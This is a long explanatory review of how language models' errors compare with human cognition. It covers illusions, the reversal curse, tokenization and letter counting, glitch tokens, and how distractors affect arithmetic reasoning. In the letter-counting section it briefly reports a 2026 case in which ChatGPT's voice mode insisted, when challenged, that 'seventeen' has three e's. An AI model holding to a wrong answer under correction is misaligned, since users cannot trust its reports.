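For a real illusion, Ullman counted an answer as humanlike if it either described what people see or identified the picture as an illusion, so the results don't show which illusions, if any, changed how the models processed the pictures. Vo and colleagues used a stricter test with six illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. Five models gave the physically correct answer for about 78% of the originals but only 24% of versions altered to reverse the answer. They mostly gave the textbook answer to both, which suggests that they were relying on memory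 rather than making a distorted comparison. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) likewise found that many models kept the same answer even when a change to the picture made it wrong.

Some hidden-picture failures come from the format of the input rather than from text. *SemVink* (2025) used pictures whose hidden content people can find by viewing them from further away. Models missed the content at full size but found it when the researchers shrank the images.

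No 2026 study appears to have shown the same altered illusions to people and current models. Ullman assumed it was obvious how a person would see the pictures. That is reasonable for a plain duck, but less so when viewers are falsely told that the picture is an illusion. Some people would probably believe it, at least at first.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations are partly compatible, because a language model may ignore visual details when it has a strong expectation or too many objects to keep apart. Researchers could separate their effects by varying familiarity and crowding independently. For example, they could ask a model to count the legs of a five-legged dog and an invented five-legged creature, each shown both alone and in a crowd. If prior knowledge causes the errors, the model should fail mainly on the dog. If binding causes them, it should fail mainly in the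 crowds. If the model has never learned to count from its visual features, it should fail in all four cases, even though a probe can recover the number.

A probe shows only that the information is present in the model. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers would have to change the internal signal for the number of legs and see whether the answer changes. They should also show the pictures to people, both briefly and without a time limit, because the binding account predicts that models will get wrong the same pictures that people get wrong when they see them only briefly.

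For illusions, researchers could vary the real difference between two lines or circles in small steps. To a person, the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure look equal only when one is physically longer. A model that processes the figure in the same way should call the lines equal at a similar difference in length, and should report a difference once it is large enough. A model repeating text about the illusion should keep calling the lines equal long after the difference is obvious.

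## Is the reversal curse a nonhuman failure of memory?

Language models can store a fact and still fail to use it. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions that need "B is A". For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name. People usually seem able to use a fact in either direction, so the failure may be a sign that people and models remember differently.

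### Facts that work in one direction

The celebrity test is only suggestive. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the famous child only where it had already named the parent, and they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right, so its score of 33% is very low. But they didn't know which facts GPT-4 had seen, or in which order. OpenAI may also have trained it not to discuss private individuals, though Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name appears in far less text than her son's, and a film fan who had once read it might not recognize it either.

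To control what a model had learned, the researchers invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences about them. Some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). They used 30 facts of each kind, with 30 wordings per fact.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
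|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description. It had apparently learned nothing that helped it recall the name from the description. Using larger models, wording each fact in more ways and adding other facts in both orders did not help.

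When the researchers put a sentence in the prompt instead, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it almost perfectly.

### Why "A is B" doesn't teach "B is A"

Training on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" works roughly like this:

1. The model reads "Uriah Hawthorne composed" and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. Training adjusts the weights so that "Abyssal Melodies" becomes likelier after those words.
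3. The model also has to predict "Uriah Hawthorne", but only from whatever came before the name. The title comes later, so the model can't use it.
4. No step therefore rewards the model for getting from the title to the composer.

Suppose a simple model keeps a separate score for each pair of cue and answer, and every score starts at 0. The model learns two facts, one about Hawthorne's symphony and one about Barrington's film. Training raises the score for each right answer to 2 and lowers the score for the wrong one to −2. The probability of the right answer is e^(right score) ÷ (e^(right score) + e^(wrong score)).

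| Cue | Score for right answer | Score for wrong answer | Probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uriah Hawthorne | 2 | −2 | 98% |
| Daphne Barrington | 2 | −2 | 98% |
| Abyssal Melodies | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A Journey Through Time | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The titles never served as cues, so training never changed their scores, and the model can only guess between the two names. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) similarly proves that training a simplified language model in one direction leaves the weights it needs for the reverse answers at exactly zero.

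A real network uses the same weights for many cues, so learning one direction could in principle help with the other. Berglund and colleagues note that it would make sense for training to change how the model represents the title as well as the composer. But each adjustment only improves the current prediction and does not prepare the model for later questions.

Reversal failures seem to come from word order rather than from a misunderstanding of inverse relations such as "parent" and "child". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches this conclusion by using artificial facts to separate the two explanations. When the training data showed facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

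### Remedies

If the training objective causes the curse, a different objective should remove it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Lv, Zhang and colleagues tested this with GLM, a language model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks from the text on both sides. They also adapted Llama to learn by filling in blanks. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained on each text twice, once normally and once with its segments in reverse order. Words within a segment stayed in their normal order, so names could stay intact. The table shows how often models gave the right name for a description after learning facts that put the name first.

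| Source | Model | Training | Right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | GLM-2B | Next token | 0% |
| Lv and colleagues | GLM-2B | Filling in blanks | 88.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-7B | Next token | 0% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-7B | Filling in blanks | 68.3% |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Next token | 0% |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Next token, with reversed copies | 99.0% |

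The GLM comparison is good evidence that the curse comes from how a model learns, not from a fixed limit of the network. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and are also less prone to the curse.

Both remedies have gaps. When the training text gave the description before the name, filling in blanks barely helped Llama produce the description from the name. Reversed copies raised Llama-2's score on that task from 4% to 70%. But in another experiment, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, and with reversed copies a model could name a person from all six biographical details about 99% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. The original biographies put the name before all the details, so the reversed copies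 taught the model to produce the name after all of them together. A person who knows someone's birthday can often name them from the date alone.

### One stored fact or two

A model that answers correctly in both directions might store one fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigates which.

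The researchers compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide words. In the first, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, as Google's BERT does. In the second, an ordinary left-to-right model reads a sentence with words hidden and learns to write out the full sentence. Most facts appeared in both orders during training, so the models could learn that relations are reversible, but the test facts appeared in only one. Models trained on next-token prediction scored near zero on the reverse questions. The last column below shows the results when the researchers never hid the first item in a sentence, such as the director's name.

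| Test facts | Fill in hidden words | Rewrite from a masked copy | First item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

A model that was never trained to predict the director from the film could not do so later, even though its training data included many other facts in both orders. The successful models were trained on the reverse prediction rather than inferring it. The second method's model still processed text from left to right, so processing text in that order doesn't prevent success.

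Coda-Forno and colleagues then recorded the models' internal activity just before they answered. If a fact and its reverse shared one record, the activity for the two questions should have been more alike than for unrelated facts. The two patterns of activity stayed far apart under both methods.

A standard "reverse this" transformation could still link the activity patterns for a fact and its reversal, even if the patterns are distant. To check, the researchers subtracted the activity for each reversed fact from the activity for the original, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. For the model that rewrote masked copies, the classifier did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. For the model that filled in hidden words, it mostly failed when the other fact had the same subject. Coda-Forno and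 colleagues conclude that both methods store a fact and its reversal as two entries.

That is plausible, but activity just before an answer measures storage only indirectly. The two questions need different answers, so the activity has to differ even if the model uses a single record for both. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier could detect only linear patterns. Their two analyses also give conflicting results about which method groups facts more strongly by subject.

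A more direct test would retrain a model using only name-first sentences stating that Barrington directed a different film, then ask who directed that film. If the model has one record for both directions, its answer should change to Barrington. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing a fact in an ordinary model did not change the reverse. Making the same edit in a model with two-way training would show whether that training had produced a single record.

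### Choosing an answer and recalling it

Models can often pick out a reverse answer that they can't produce. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained chat models on the fictitious celebrities and asked each question both openly and with four options, where guessing would score 25%. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
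|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

(For open questions, the score is the share of the right words that appeared in the answer.)

In the second row, the options supply the missing names. The model can go from each name to its description, the direction it learned, and choose the name whose description matches the question. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had learned the fact in both directions but couldn't express it.

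The last row is stranger, because the model could produce most of the names unaided but could hardly pick them from a list. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started with a name. After description-first training, they could not recall the description from the name. A person who can produce a name unaided will usually recognise it in a list, so this failure may be less humanlike than the reversal curse itself.

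Newer models still show the curse, but much more weakly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, first checking whether a model had stored each fact by having it complete the original passage. GPT-5 could answer questions in the original order for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and reverse questions for 74%. When it reasoned before answering, that gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which their developers have since replaced.

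Berglund and colleagues had warned that large training sets would hide the curse, because they contain many facts in both orders. A gap of 9 points therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 has mostly learned to reverse facts. To find out whether the curse itself has weakened, researchers would have to teach current models new facts in one order only.

Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues infer that models know the two-way association but fail to recall it. Lin and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since a model can choose correctly by checking each option in the forward direction. Reasoning might help similarly, by letting the model think of candidates and test them. Calderon and colleagues instead compare reasoning to the effort that brings back a word on the tip of one's tongue.

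### Alphabets, word pairs and other animals

People also have trouble with reverse order, at least in long sequences. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues gave GPT-4 a line of the US anthem, and it supplied the next one, "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". When they gave it that second line, it couldn't name the one before. Many people would have to sing the anthem up to that point to answer. *RECALL* (2025) describes a comparable detour in language models, in which repeated phrases in the training text lead a model from later words back to earlier ones.

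Word pairs are a closer match to "A is B" than the alphabet is. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, report that people who have studied a pair of words recall the first from the second almost as well as the second from the first. With groups of three words and longer lists, people recall the words better in forward order. The alphabet is therefore a poor guide to how people remember a single fact.

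Equal scores could still come from two separate links of equal strength. Psychologists have tried to settle this by testing people on the same pair twice. If the links were separate, success in one direction should barely predict success in the other. Caplan (2006) reports that results in opposite directions are correlated nearly as highly as results from two tests in the same direction, which suggests a single record. In *An Autoassociative Neural Network Model of Paired-Associate Learning*, Rizzuto and Kahana likewise found that a simulated network fitted human results better when its forward and backward links were closely matched in strength.

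But Aenugu and Huber caution that memory can look symmetric because people with good memories tend to do well on both tests, and easy pairs tend to be remembered on both. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* also reports that when the words in a pair are related in meaning, memory for the two directions can change separately, which is evidence against a single record. Facts about real people and things usually connect related ideas, so human memory for facts may be closer to two records than the results for unrelated words suggest.

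Rehearsal might explain some of the symmetry. Someone memorising "ship, lemon" may repeat "ship, lemon, ship, lemon", so "ship" also comes straight after "lemon". Repeating "ship, lemon, glove" never puts "ship" straight after "lemon". A learner that stored only which word comes next would therefore recall pairs equally well in both directions but triples better forwards, which is the pattern Kahana and Caplan found. If this is right, people rehearsing a pair give themselves the two-way training that GPT-3 lacked.

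Researchers can also test reversal in animals. They train an animal to choose B after seeing A, then show it B and see whether it chooses A. Like a language model, the animal has never been rewarded for going backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Timo van Kerkoerle and others as evidence that primates often fail to reverse what they have learned in one temporal order. If so, the curse is not unique to machines, even though it is unlike human performance. Monkey brains are built much more like ours than language models are, so a failure to reverse would be weak evidence of a radically different architecture.

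### Better storage or a remembered episode

People may also reverse facts by remembering the occasion on which they learned them. Someone who recalls reading "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" can use that sentence to answer either what Hawthorne composed or who composed Abyssal Melodies. Language models also do well when the sentence is in their prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, put the whole set of celebrity facts into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the model chose the right name nearly every time. After training on the same facts instead, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had come at the end of training sentences.

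The researchers also had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the facts, then added these to the training data. The score on reverse questions was then about as high as with the facts in the prompt. This resembles a person thinking over a new fact after reading it.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested the value of a remembered episode more directly in *Latent learning*. They trained small models on invented relations, and these models failed almost completely on reversals held out of training. The researchers then gave other models a simulated memory that put the original text back in front of them, mixed with irrelevant texts, and these models did very well. But they needed practice at using the memory, from training texts that contained a relation and its reverse together. Without such texts, they got only about 12% right.

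The paper compares this memory to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps store and replay experiences. Rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and later ran straight to the food or water when they needed it. Damage to the hippocampus impairs this kind of learning in some experiments, though not all. The models' memory was unrealistically good because the researchers always supplied a relevant text, whereas a person has to find the right memory from a poor cue. The experiment shows that remembered episodes would be enough to avoid the curse, but it doesn't show that people rely on them.

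People with amnesia could provide a strong test. Some patients with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas can slowly learn new facts without remembering the lessons. If they can answer questions in the order they practised but not in reverse, then healthy people probably rely on memories of the lessons to reverse facts. If the patients do equally well in both directions, the human advantage is more likely to lie in how people store facts.

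Researchers could also teach healthy people the facts about the fictitious celebrities, always in one order, while giving half the participants a distracting task to keep them from rehearsing. If rehearsal creates the reverse link, the distracted group should do much worse on reverse questions but only a little worse on direct ones. Researchers could test everyone again months later, when they have forgotten the lessons but still know some of the facts, to see whether people lose the ability to reverse a fact as they forget learning it.

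## What do spelling, counting and glitch-token errors show?

Some well-known language model errors may start in the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. The model receives only an identifying number for each token. An error caused by tokenization reflects the input format, so it is poor evidence about how the model thinks.

### How text becomes tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters as tokens (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). A program finds the two tokens that most often appear side by side in a large body of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Suppose the text consists of "berry" six times, "her" three times, "dry" twice and "merry" once.

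| Merge | Most frequent pair | Times it occurs | "berry" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 10 | b, er, r, y |
| 2 | r + y | 9 | b, er, ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 7 | b, erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 6 | berry |

The tokenizer splits a new word by applying the same merges in the same order, so "strawberry" becomes "s", "t", "r", "a", "w" and "berry". A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges. According to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), the word typically reaches a model as "st", "raw" and "berry".

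The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the word contains two r's. *CUTE* (2024), a test of how well models know the spelling of their tokens, points out that models can only infer the letters from context, such as text in which somebody spells a word out. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) notes that people hardly ever write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them.

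### Counting letters

In 2024 many models said that "strawberry" has two r's. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models, mostly from 2024, on strings of four to ten characters and had them reply with only a number. On average the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time, and the best, GPT-4o, did so 89.5% of the time. Finding a letter's position was harder. On average they located its last occurrence correctly 32.4% of the time.

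*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small open models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 still score close to the 33% expected from guessing. Leading models now get "strawberry" right, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples from November 2025 in which slight changes, such as an extra r in the word, still caused errors in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These examples came from deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how often such errors happen. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters.

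In September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" has three e's (it has four), and it kept to that answer even after spelling the word aloud letter by letter (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). An OpenAI employee said that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. The ordinary language model in *State Stream Transformer (SST)* likewise wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then counted two r's instead of three. Once a model has spelled a word correctly, the tokenizer no longer obscures the letters, so both errors must have arisen later. Each model may have already settled on a likely answer, and the spelling did not change it.

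Uzan and Pinter looked for properties of the strings that went with errors. These are the correlations with GPT-4o's accuracy, where a negative number means that accuracy falls as the property increases:

| Property | Counting a letter | Finding its first position | Finding its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the string | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Length of the string | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
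| Correct answer | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Length of the token that holds the letter | n/a | −0.25 | −0.26 |

The number of tokens had almost no effect on counting accuracy, but letters that occurred more often were harder to count. Long tokens caused the most errors in identifying letters' positions, which suggests that a model encodes which letters a token contains better than it encodes their order.

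The first row doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause of miscounting. Letters inside a token are hidden from the model whether the string is one token or three, so comparing different splits can't show how well the model would count if no letters were hidden.

### Adding numbers

The effect of tokens on arithmetic is easier to isolate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received long numbers in groups of three digits, counted from the left, whereas people group digits from the right. Singh and Strouse could force grouping from the right by adding commas, because the tokenizer never puts a comma and a digit in the same token.

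| | No commas | Commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5's accuracy on such problems | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4's accuracy on such problems | 84.4% | 98.9% |

For GPT-3.5, unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas, so the familiarity of commas in written numbers probably doesn't explain why they helped. Separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, and neither did adding spaces to give the model more tokens to work with.

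When the sum had more digits than either number, as in the example, GPT-3.5's accuracy without commas was only 8.25%. In nearly all the failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Having more carries makes sums harder for people but had no clear effect on GPT-3.5.

The misaligned groups may explain why the fourth digit is the weak point. In the example, the first groups add up to 1,182, and a carry from the right makes 1,183. The answer's first token holds only 118, so the 3 starts the next token, out of line with the groups it came from. With commas, each group in the answer comes from the two groups directly above it, plus any carry.

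Singh and Strouse take such a regular error as a sign that the model was following a systematic procedure, not just recalling similar sums. When they gave it examples that rewrote the problem with commas before solving it, the model became almost as accurate as it was when the commas were already there. So it could regroup the digits but didn't do so unprompted. These models are now long out of date, and the gap was already smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

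### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave bizarrely. The best known, " SolidGoldMagikarp", was the username of a prolific Reddit poster. Some of the tokens led a model to insult Watkins. Many produced different replies on repeated attempts, even at a setting that should always give the same reply. OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem in ChatGPT by mid-February 2023, but not in its older models.

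Developers build the tokenizer first, often from different text than they later use to train the model, and this mismatch causes glitch-token errors. A username that appears in thousands of posts in the tokenizer's text gets its own token. If those posts are missing from the training text, the token almost never appears during training, so training barely adjusts the numbers that represent it inside the model.

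*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turned this explanation into a method for finding such tokens. Land and Bartolo look for tokens whose internal numbers resemble those of tokens known never to occur in training, then ask the model to repeat each candidate. A model that can't repeat a token has probably not learned it. They found that between 0.1% and 1% of a typical vocabulary is severely undertrained, or 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. The method's success is good evidence for the explanation, because the internal numbers predict which tokens will fail before anyone tries them.

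A person can read out the letters of an unknown word, but a model that receives an untrained token has no smaller parts to read. This explains why the model fails, but not why it produces an insult instead of saying that it doesn't recognise the word. The models had probably seen few examples of people admitting that they didn't recognise a word.

### Giving models the letters

If tokens cause spelling errors, a model that receives separate letters should make far fewer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this without retraining. Each letter is also a token, so they could feed a model "cat" as c, a, t. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance on text cut into single characters and 93.4% on text cut at random. Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and 87.7%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0% and 73.1%. The models had never trained on such text, so they must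 already have learned a good deal about how their tokens are spelled.

Splitting words into separate letters raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, which removed only about a fifth of its errors. Grouping digits from the right helped more, raising its accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%. On the CUTE spelling test, however, splitting the text into single characters lowered the scores of all three models by 5.7 to 15.3 percentage points. An unfamiliar format itself lowers accuracy, so these results probably understate how much a model would gain if it had been trained on separate letters from the start.

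Byte-level models are a better test because they learn from single bytes, and each English letter is one byte. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the token-based model Olmo 3 into a byte-level one. They added spelling exercises, about 0.04% of the training data, and gave Olmo 3 the same further training for comparison.

| Model | Input | Spelling exercises | Score on CUTE |
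|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Tokens | No | 56.9 |
| Olmo 3 with further training | Tokens | Yes | 72.9 |
| Bolmo | Bytes | Yes | 78.6 |
| Three earlier byte-level models | Bytes | No | 50.8 to 54.2 |

Further training accounts for 16.0 points of Bolmo's 21.7-point gain over Olmo 3, and the change to bytes accounts for the other 5.7. The earlier byte-level models received every letter and still did worse than Olmo 3, perhaps because they had trained on less text. So a model needs training in using letters as well as access to them. Bolmo isn't a pure test, since most of its weights come from a token-based model and it groups bytes into larger chunks internally.

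Cosma and colleagues studied how models learn spelling from tokens alone. They trained small networks on 19 tasks with made-up words, such as removing a letter or reversing the order of words. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter words, the rise came after 180,000 training steps in a network with 45 million weights and after 81,000 in one with 150 million. A network with 10 million weights showed no such rise in 750,000 steps, but with a small add-on that gave it access to the letters in each token, the rise came after 77,000.

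They explain the delay with a theory in which a network learns one link at a time between a word and a letter, and its ability appears once enough links join up. The theory predicts that

training time before the ability appears ∝ √(vocabulary size × letters per word)

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the time by about 1.41. In the two larger networks, the time grew by factors of 1.44 and 1.36. Cosma and colleagues conclude that a model learns spelling much as it learns any other fact that people seldom write down, which fits the view that errors reflect how a model was trained. However, their networks were tiny and learned from artificial text.

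Studies of larger models' internal activity also suggest that information about a word's letters is often available. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that models store each word's spelling regardless of the question. It also reports a separate signal that appears late in processing, depends on the question and grows with model size. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* attributes small models' errors to the late stage of processing, where the network suppresses information about letters that it encoded earlier.

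### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

In 2024, many models ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Tokenisation could explain the error, because the digits after the point reach the model as "11" and "9", and 11 is the larger number. But when the research organisation Transluce examined a Llama model that made the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.11, it found activity in neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Silencing such neurons could correct the answer.

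A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Introducing Transluce* describes a similar case. Llama answered that there were no "rs" in "berry" while neurons related to Indian cities and currency were active ("Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees). After the reader silenced those neurons, the model answered two. In both cases the model seems to have mistaken what the question was about, which is closer to misunderstanding than to blindness.

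Such repairs need a control, since silencing an equal number of unrelated neurons might also change an unstable answer. The token explanation could also be partly right, if having "11" as a single token triggers the associations with verses and dates. Children learning decimals often make the same error, judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9. For software versions, that order is correct.

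### People who don't notice the parts of words

People may not notice the separate sounds in their speech either. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues studied Portuguese adults who had never learned to read. Most of them found it very hard to remove the first sound from a spoken word, while adults from a similar background who had learned to read late in life did much better. The first group could hear the difference between words that differ by one sound, but they lacked practice at treating a sound as a separate thing, which learning an alphabet provides. The spelling exercises seem to have done something similar for Olmo 3.

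Skilled readers miss parts of words too. When people cross out every "t" in a passage, they tend to miss the one in "the" more often than those in rarer words. One explanation is that readers take in very common words as wholes, much as byte-pair encoding gives common strings their own tokens. Models also tend to count too few letters, according to Uzan and Pinter. But the number of tokens in a string made almost no difference, whereas models should miscount single-token strings most if whole-word tokens worked like familiar words. A reader who has missed a letter can look at the page again, while a model has to reconstruct the spelling from memory.

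Every reader takes in text in units of some smallest size. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on the same forum, suggests asking a model that reads single characters to count the strokes in the Chinese character 罐. The model would have the same trouble counting strokes that a model reading tokens has counting letters.

### Separating the code from the thinking

A person who received every word as a code number, and knew its spelling only from what others had said, would probably miscount letters too. Miscounting the letters in a word that hasn't been spelled out is therefore about as likely from a humanlike mind as from an alien one, so it is very weak evidence for either. The same is true of errors caused by misaligned digits and untrained tokens. Spelling a word correctly and then miscounting its letters is much stranger, because few literate adults would do that with a word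 as short as "seventeen" and insist on the answer when challenged.

To find out how common the second kind of error is, researchers could give current models the same count in three forms: an invented word, the same word with its letters separated, and a list of coloured balls in a matching order. Using invented words would prevent models from relying on memorised answers. If the code causes the errors, most should disappear once the letters are separated. If the models are bad at keeping count, they should fail on the same items in all three forms. Researchers could also read the letters and colours aloud once to people, without letting them take notes, to see whether they lose count in the same places as the models.

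## Do distractors and rewording show pattern matching instead of reasoning?

A model may miscount letters because it never received the individual letters. Missing input doesn't explain why a model solves a school arithmetic problem but fails after a small change in the wording. Some researchers take this failure as evidence that the model was matching the problem to similar ones in its training data instead of reasoning. Whether the failure supports that conclusion depends on what they changed and how a person would respond to the same change.

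### One problem, three changes

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Researchers can alter a problem like this in three ways without changing the method for solving it.

| Change | Example | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
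| New names and numbers | Priya picks 31 plums, then 40, then twice 31 | 133 | Whether the model learned the method or just this problem |
| A true but irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 | Whether it can tell which facts matter |
| An unrelated sentence | Cats sleep for most of their lives | 190 | Whether it can ignore text that isn't part of the problem |

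When the problem included the clause about small kiwis, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

### New numbers and a new order

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates. They filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers to make 50 tests of 100 questions, then ran 25 models on them. Scores varied from test to test, and Gemma 2 9B's best score was more than 12 percentage points above its worst. The researchers took such variation as a sign of fragile reasoning.

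But chance alone could produce a gap of this size. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, its best and worst scores on 50 such tests will typically differ by about 16 points. A more telling result is that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. The models may have seen some of the originals in training. That would inflate their scores on the originals, but it wouldn't show that they also solved the new versions by pattern matching.

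In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models that Alice has four sisters and one brother, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. Over 60 attempts, GPT-4 was almost never right. When Alice had one sister and four brothers, it was almost always right, so chance can't explain the results. Models could also say how many girls are in the family, which requires the same sum. So they could add, and they knew that Alice is a girl, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

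It is still unclear why GPT-4 managed this with one set of numbers and not another. One number may have been a more likely answer, as in McCoy and colleagues' cipher tests. Nezhurina and colleagues also found strong fluctuations in two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the models' reasoning is easily disturbed, but not that it is absent, because in most cases the larger models' correct answers came with correct reasoning.

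Sentence order can also affect accuracy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models rules made of invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked for a proof. With 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules came in the order the proof needed them, and between 76.0% and 84.5% of the time in other orders. On 220 school math problems, its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% when the sentences were reordered. In one of these problems, a man withdraws money, spends half of his remaining banknotes after he gets home, and triples the rest. He lost ten notes on the way home, but this is mentioned only in the last sentence before the question. A model subtracted the ten notes last instead of first.

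The drop on school problems probably overstates the usual effect, since the researchers found candidates for rewriting by trying different orders until a model failed. People also prefer premises in the order they need them, though earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues suggest that order doesn't drastically affect people on simple inferences like these. People and models may therefore differ in how much order affects them, rather than in whether it does.

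### Clauses that don't matter

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one sentence to each of 100 easy problems. One problem was about how many fairground tickets Jeanne still needs, and the added sentence gave the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station. They made many versions of each problem, varying the topic, the names and the size of the number. The models solved every version of at most 18% of the problems they could normally solve.

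This is a very strict standard, since a model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get 40 versions in a row right only 13% of the time. When the researchers drew 20 answers to each altered problem, the right one was among them up to 99.7% of the time. Irrelevant sentences that shared words with the original problem affected the models differently from those that didn't, while the size of the numbers in them made little difference. Accuracy improved when the prompt told models they could ignore irrelevant information, or when the worked example contained some. The models could therefore disregard irrelevant facts to some extent but didn't do so reliably unless prompted.

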